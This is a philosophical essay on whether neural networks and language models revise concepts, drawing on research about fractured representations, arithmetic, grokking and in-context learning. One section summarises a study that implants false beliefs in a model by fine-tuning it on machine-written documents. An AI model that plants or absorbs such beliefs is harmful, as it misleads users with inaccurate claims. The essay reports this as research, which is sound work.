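*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a point's position and outputs the point's colour, so running it on every point produces the whole picture. Plotting one neuron's activation at every point also gives a picture, which shows everything that neuron does.

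One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and software bred variations of them. The other had the same layout but started with random weights, and the researchers trained it in the usual way to copy the skull. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. Changing one of its weights can alter the mouth's height while leaving the skull recognisable. In the other network, the two sides match only in the last layer, and changing any single weight distorts the picture with no obvious meaning.

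Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because information about one thing is split into disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. Widening the skull's eyes might take only one change in the Picbreeder network. In the other network, it would take separate changes for each eye and might also remove part of the jaw.

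The disorder might be an illusion from looking at single neurons, as with the linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT. To check this, the researchers plotted combinations of neurons and moved the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered. But it had only one picture to learn, and nothing in its training rewarded it for using the symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues also found signs of fracture in language models. In all three trials of each sum, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but wrongly answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 got such sums right. They point out that this doesn't show that GPT-4 has one procedure for counting, since the disordered network also draws a perfect skull. This means that evidence against their hypothesis can't come from correct answers and has to come from examining the network's internals.

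### Arithmetic by many rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined the internals of four language models of up to 70 billion weights as the models answered arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. In Llama 3 8B, a set of components accounted for 96% of the model's performance on such problems. In its later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

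They could match 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron is active on subtractions whose answers lie between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of those answers. Together, such rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a second neuron raises the scores of answers ending in 8, which narrows the options to 158, 168 and 178, and a third raises the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three rules.

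Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models do arithmetic with many local rules, rather than a general algorithm or a memorised list of sums. Early in training, the rules already explained most of the model's arithmetic, and they gradually became more like the final set. Training therefore improved a collection of rules without replacing it with the method children learn at school. As with Othello-GPT, though, the rules may together amount to one algorithm.

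A newer result suggests that at least some of this machinery is shared. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, even though it arranges the months in a circle and could in principle count around it. It uses the same addition mechanism for other tasks. The mechanism's patterns repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps rather than every 12, which suits decimal numbers.

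These findings are compatible, because one is about how a model adds and the other is about whether different tasks use the same mechanism to add. Even if that shared mechanism is a collection of rules, correcting it could affect answers about months as well as plain sums. The mechanism is therefore a better candidate for a single concept than GPT-3's separate ways of counting pencils and geese.

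### When fractured representations become unified

Ordinary training doesn't always produce fracture. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that networks trained on sequences produced by several independent hidden processes learned to track each process separately, even when they had room to represent every combination. For example, with two processes of three states each, a network would track two sets of three possibilities instead of all nine combinations.

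In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) think the evidence on large language models is mixed. Researchers have found orderly arrangements of activations for colours and days of the week, but also that GPT-5 follows instructions 18.3% less well after changes to a prompt that don't affect its meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may have unified representations of subjects that their training data cover well and fractured representations of other subjects. If so, a model's concept of water would be easier to revise than its concept of an obscure solvent.

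They also trained networks to be more orderly. A second network learned to compress the first network's activations, while the first was trained to do its task and to be easy to compress. When they used this method on a picture of a butterfly, the neurons followed the butterfly's symmetry much more closely.

Their other task was division modulo 97. An ordinary network answered at least 99% of its training examples correctly within 1,000 steps, but for tens of thousands of steps it got almost none of the held-back examples right. At about 79,000 steps, it could do nearly all of them. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Orderly patterns had been forming inside the network long before its answers improved. With the second network's help, training typically took about a twelfth as many steps.

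Grokking is probably the clearest case of a network replacing special cases with something more general. It happens without new evidence, when the network already gets its training examples right. In this run, the change was driven partly by weight decay, a rule that keeps shrinking the weights. Scientists also revise theories to make them simpler, but they can compare the old theory with the new one and say what was wrong with it. Nothing in the experiment suggests the network made such a comparison.

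### Human concepts are patchy too

A network's fractured concept may resemble a human one. Someone who gives correct change at a market stall may get the same sum wrong on paper. Historical terms such as "heavier than" and "dephlogisticated air" were not unified either. Few of the concepts that scientists have revised were perfectly unified, so a concept does not need to be perfectly unified to be revised.

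Kumar and colleagues accept that people may hold several representations of one thing at once. They suggest that people do this deliberately and temporarily while deciding which is best, but add that much about this is unknown. The confusion of mass with weight is a counterexample, because it lasted for centuries and nobody chose it.

Kumar and colleagues make a stronger point with the example of a person who has two maps and suddenly realises that both show the same place. From then on, the person can use a correction to one map to correct the other, without further data. They say that such deliberate reorganisation has "no clear analog in LLMs today". Further training can still change a model's representations, so the important difference may be how far a correction spreads rather than how many pieces the concept has.

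### New structures within a conversation

A language model's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, but its activations depend on everything in the prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, tested whether a prompt could give familiar words a new structure. They placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" on a grid and wrote lists by stepping from each word to one of its neighbours. The model saw only the lists, but when they were long enough, its activations for the words fairly suddenly took on the shape of the grid.

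The experiment drew on conceptual role theory, which would treat a word's new neighbours as a new role. But the new role didn't always replace the old one. When the words were days of the week, the structure in the prompt appeared in the activations without overriding the days' usual order.

A simpler process might also produce the grid. A word's activations include information from the words before it, which in these lists are its neighbours. Neighbouring words could therefore have similar activations even if the model did nothing further with the structure.

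Later work gives some support to this more modest interpretation. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use such structures in simple tasks. Models with publicly available weights often failed, even when their activations contained the structure, and the best commercial models were also unreliable. By Harding's standards, the activations carried information that the model made little use of, so it would be premature to say that the model had revised its concept of an apple.

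### Implanting false facts

Changes to a model's weights persist after a conversation ends. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues studied a technique in which researchers fine-tune a model on many documents, written by a language model, that take a false claim for granted. To measure how deeply the model had absorbed the claim, they tested whether it affected answers to related questions, including estimates several steps removed; whether it survived challenges and the model's own scrutiny; and whether probes showed that the model represented it the same way as facts it had learned normally.

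The technique often succeeded on all three measures. Stating the claim in a prompt, or editing a few of the model's weights directly, had a shallower effect. A correction can therefore spread well beyond the sentences used to make it, which is some evidence against severe fracture. But claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were easier to dislodge, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

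This resistance resembles how people, on Quine's account, protect beliefs that support many others, but it protects established beliefs whether or not they are true. A model trained before a scientific revolution might resist the new theory for the same reason. When the technique succeeds, the model's beliefs become less accurate because they now match the text.

Changing a belief about water differs from changing the concept of water. If documents claimed that water boils at 120 °C at sea level, a model that accepted the claim would presumably still be wrong about water. If the documents instead used "water" for any clear drinkable liquid, the model might acquire a different concept. Quine would deny that a sharp line separates these cases, but they can still differ in what would count as an error afterwards.

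### Ducks, eiders and cancer

Cappelen and Dever describe a network that recognises photographs of Pacific black ducks. Its programmers now want one that recognises eiders, a different kind of duck. They give another program the network's weights and a description of an eider's typical colouring, and that program adjusts the weights. The programmers collect no eider photographs, but the resulting network labels most photographs of eiders correctly.

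If the retrained network's output were still about Pacific black ducks, nearly all of it would be false. It seems better to say the output is now about eiders. The description, rather than the original photographs, now determines what the output refers to, much as Kripke allowed a description to introduce a name. On this reading, the retraining changed what the output refers to and taught the network nothing new about Pacific black ducks. But Cappelen and Dever leave the answer open, because it depends on whether passing on weights in this way also passes on the old network's reference.

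Their example of a cancer detector is harder. After its initial training, the detector keeps looking for patterns in new cases and adjusting its own categories, until it disagrees with many of the original labels. They consider three ways this could turn out:

| What doctors find | What seems to have happened |
|---|---|
| The detector is right about cases that people had mislabelled | It has better beliefs about the same subject, cancer |
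| "Cancer" lumped different conditions together, and the detector follows a medically better category | It has either refined the concept or changed the subject |
| It follows some medically unimportant pattern in blood chemistry | It has lost the subject |

Doctors could distinguish the first outcome from the last by following patients or taking biopsies, neither of which depends on the detector. More biopsies would not settle how to describe the second outcome, just as knowing the chemistry of jadeite and nephrite did not force anyone to keep or drop the word "jade". Cappelen and Dever find it plausible that many such questions have no answer until people decide how to talk about these systems. They note that similar questions would arise about a human researcher who went through the same changes while still using the word "cancer".

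A concept's subject can also change gradually. In an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Years later the villagers mistake a newcomer for him and call the newcomer Turnip. At first they have false beliefs about the man who left, but as they learn more about the newcomer, the name comes to refer to him. Retraining in many small steps could likewise move the content of W from water to clear drinkable liquids, with no single step at which the subject changed.

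The trainers set the standard of correctness for W, so it would help to ask what that standard is. If they still count activations on gin as errors, retraining that reduces those activations has improved how the network tracks water. If they start to reward activations on gin, they have probably changed what W means.

### Changing features and changing theories

In *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations*, Votsis compares changes in scientific concepts with changes in networks. He mostly uses "features" to mean the variables that a network receives as input or that an automatic method extracts from its data, not directions in activation space.

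Both kinds of change can make a representation fit its subject better. Ancient astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth. Later astronomers removed the Sun and the Moon from the category and added the Earth, Uranus and Neptune. Engineers similarly discard variables that don't help a network, or construct new ones. Votsis proposes that they could also follow the astronomers and systematically expand or contract the set of things to which a feature applies.

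He doubts that features can be empty in the way that "phlogiston" was, because a feature is by definition measurable and so always measures something, even if it is the wrong thing. This is plausible for an input such as a patient's temperature, but less convincing for directions in activation space. A language model could have a direction that is active on texts about phlogiston. The texts exist and we can measure the activation, but if the direction represents phlogiston itself rather than writing about phlogiston, it refers to nothing.

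In this comparison, engineers or their software correspond to the astronomers. They notice that a variable is inadequate, try alternatives and keep what works. Votsis is interested in what scientists and engineers can learn from each other's methods, so his comparison gives no reason to think that a trained network revises its features the way astronomers revised "planet".

### States that stand in for concepts

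In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) offers a way to describe what networks have without settling whether they have concepts. A functional concept proxy is something in a network that does everything a concept would do in one set of tasks, but not in some task outside that set. For example, W might work like a concept of water when the model predicts recipes and chemistry texts, but fail when a question combines cooking and chemistry in an unfamiliar way.

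Boge holds that concepts are stable enough to use repeatedly, but also revisable and plastic, meaning that they can gain new connections to other meaningful concepts. For example, a biology student may at first know only that "epigenetics" sounds like "genetics", and later connect it to proteins, diabetes and antibiotics. Boge argues that common training methods probably don't provide this plasticity, because they minimise one fixed measure of error, whereas people can switch from practising arithmetic to music.

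The argument is weaker for large language models than for a network that only sorts images, because predicting text is a single objective but doing it well involves arithmetic, chemistry and much else. Piantadosi and Hill expect improvements to language models, such as adding images to their training, to enrich the models' concepts gradually, as chemistry enriched the concept of water. Boge also expects that attributing concepts to networks will become easier to defend as they receive more kinds of input. A fixed objective may still limit revision, since a network can't correct an objective that rewards the wrong thing.

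Boge's other worry is that networks may develop proxies for properties that no person has a concept of. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around him. Researchers use his name for networks that succeed by relying on misleading patterns. Boge describes the opposite case, an "actually smart Hans" that relies on a real, general pattern people can't recognise.

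If further training improved such a proxy, people might notice only that the predictions got better. They would have no word for the property, so they could not say what the network had previously got wrong about it. They could not expect to learn this from the network either, since on Boge's view a proxy need not support explanations in the way a concept does.

### The four conditions applied to networks

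The cases from the history of science suggested four conditions for revising what a term stands for. The table applies these conditions to a language model's concept of something like water. "After retraining" means after people train a finished model further.

| Condition | During training | Within a conversation | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied use | Met for common subjects, doubtful for rare ones | Met only as far as the prompt provides varied cases | Met if the new data cover the old uses as well |
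| Links to other claims | Usually met, though fracture may keep some links from forming | Partly met: new links form, but models often fail to use them | Often met, since implanted facts affect related answers |
| Independent access to the referent | Mostly unmet for models trained on text | Unmet for text alone, possible if the model can make measurements | Met by the researchers, not necessarily by the model |
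| Acceptance of correction | Met only in that errors change the weights | The model can withdraw a claim, but the change normally ends with the conversation | The change lasts, but people impose it |

Independent access is the hardest condition for a text predictor to meet. Regnault could compare two thermometers because he could put both in the same bath. A text predictor is trained to match the next word, so if the writer was wrong about water, training pushes the model towards the same mistake. The condition is easier to meet for a robot whose training depends on whether it picks up a cup, or for a model that can run an experiment during a conversation. But accurate data are not enough by themselves, as the orbit study showed.

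The fourth condition is met in a weaker sense if an error changes an internal state of the system. It is met in a stronger sense if the system distinguishes how it classifies something from what the thing is, and gives up the classification when the two conflict. Putnam's speaker meets it in the stronger sense when they withdraw the word "water" because of what is in the glass, not because someone disapproved of the sentence.

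The evidence shows change in the weaker sense. Arithmetic rules improve during training, grokking produces more general solutions, and false documents can alter a model's answers on related subjects. None of this requires a model to treat its earlier state as a mistake about something. A model that says "I was wrong about that" in a conversation comes closer to doing so, but it may only be complying with the user.

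A test of the stronger sense could use two properties that had always gone together in a model's experience, as mass and weight did for people before Newton. Experimenters would let the model take measurements that distinguish the two, without telling it that anything was wrong. They would check whether it corrected its earlier answers, including ones nobody had questioned, and whether suppressing the internal states for the new distinction brought the old errors back. If the model made the corrections and those states caused them, this would be good evidence that it treated its concept as open to correction by the measurements, at least within that conversation.
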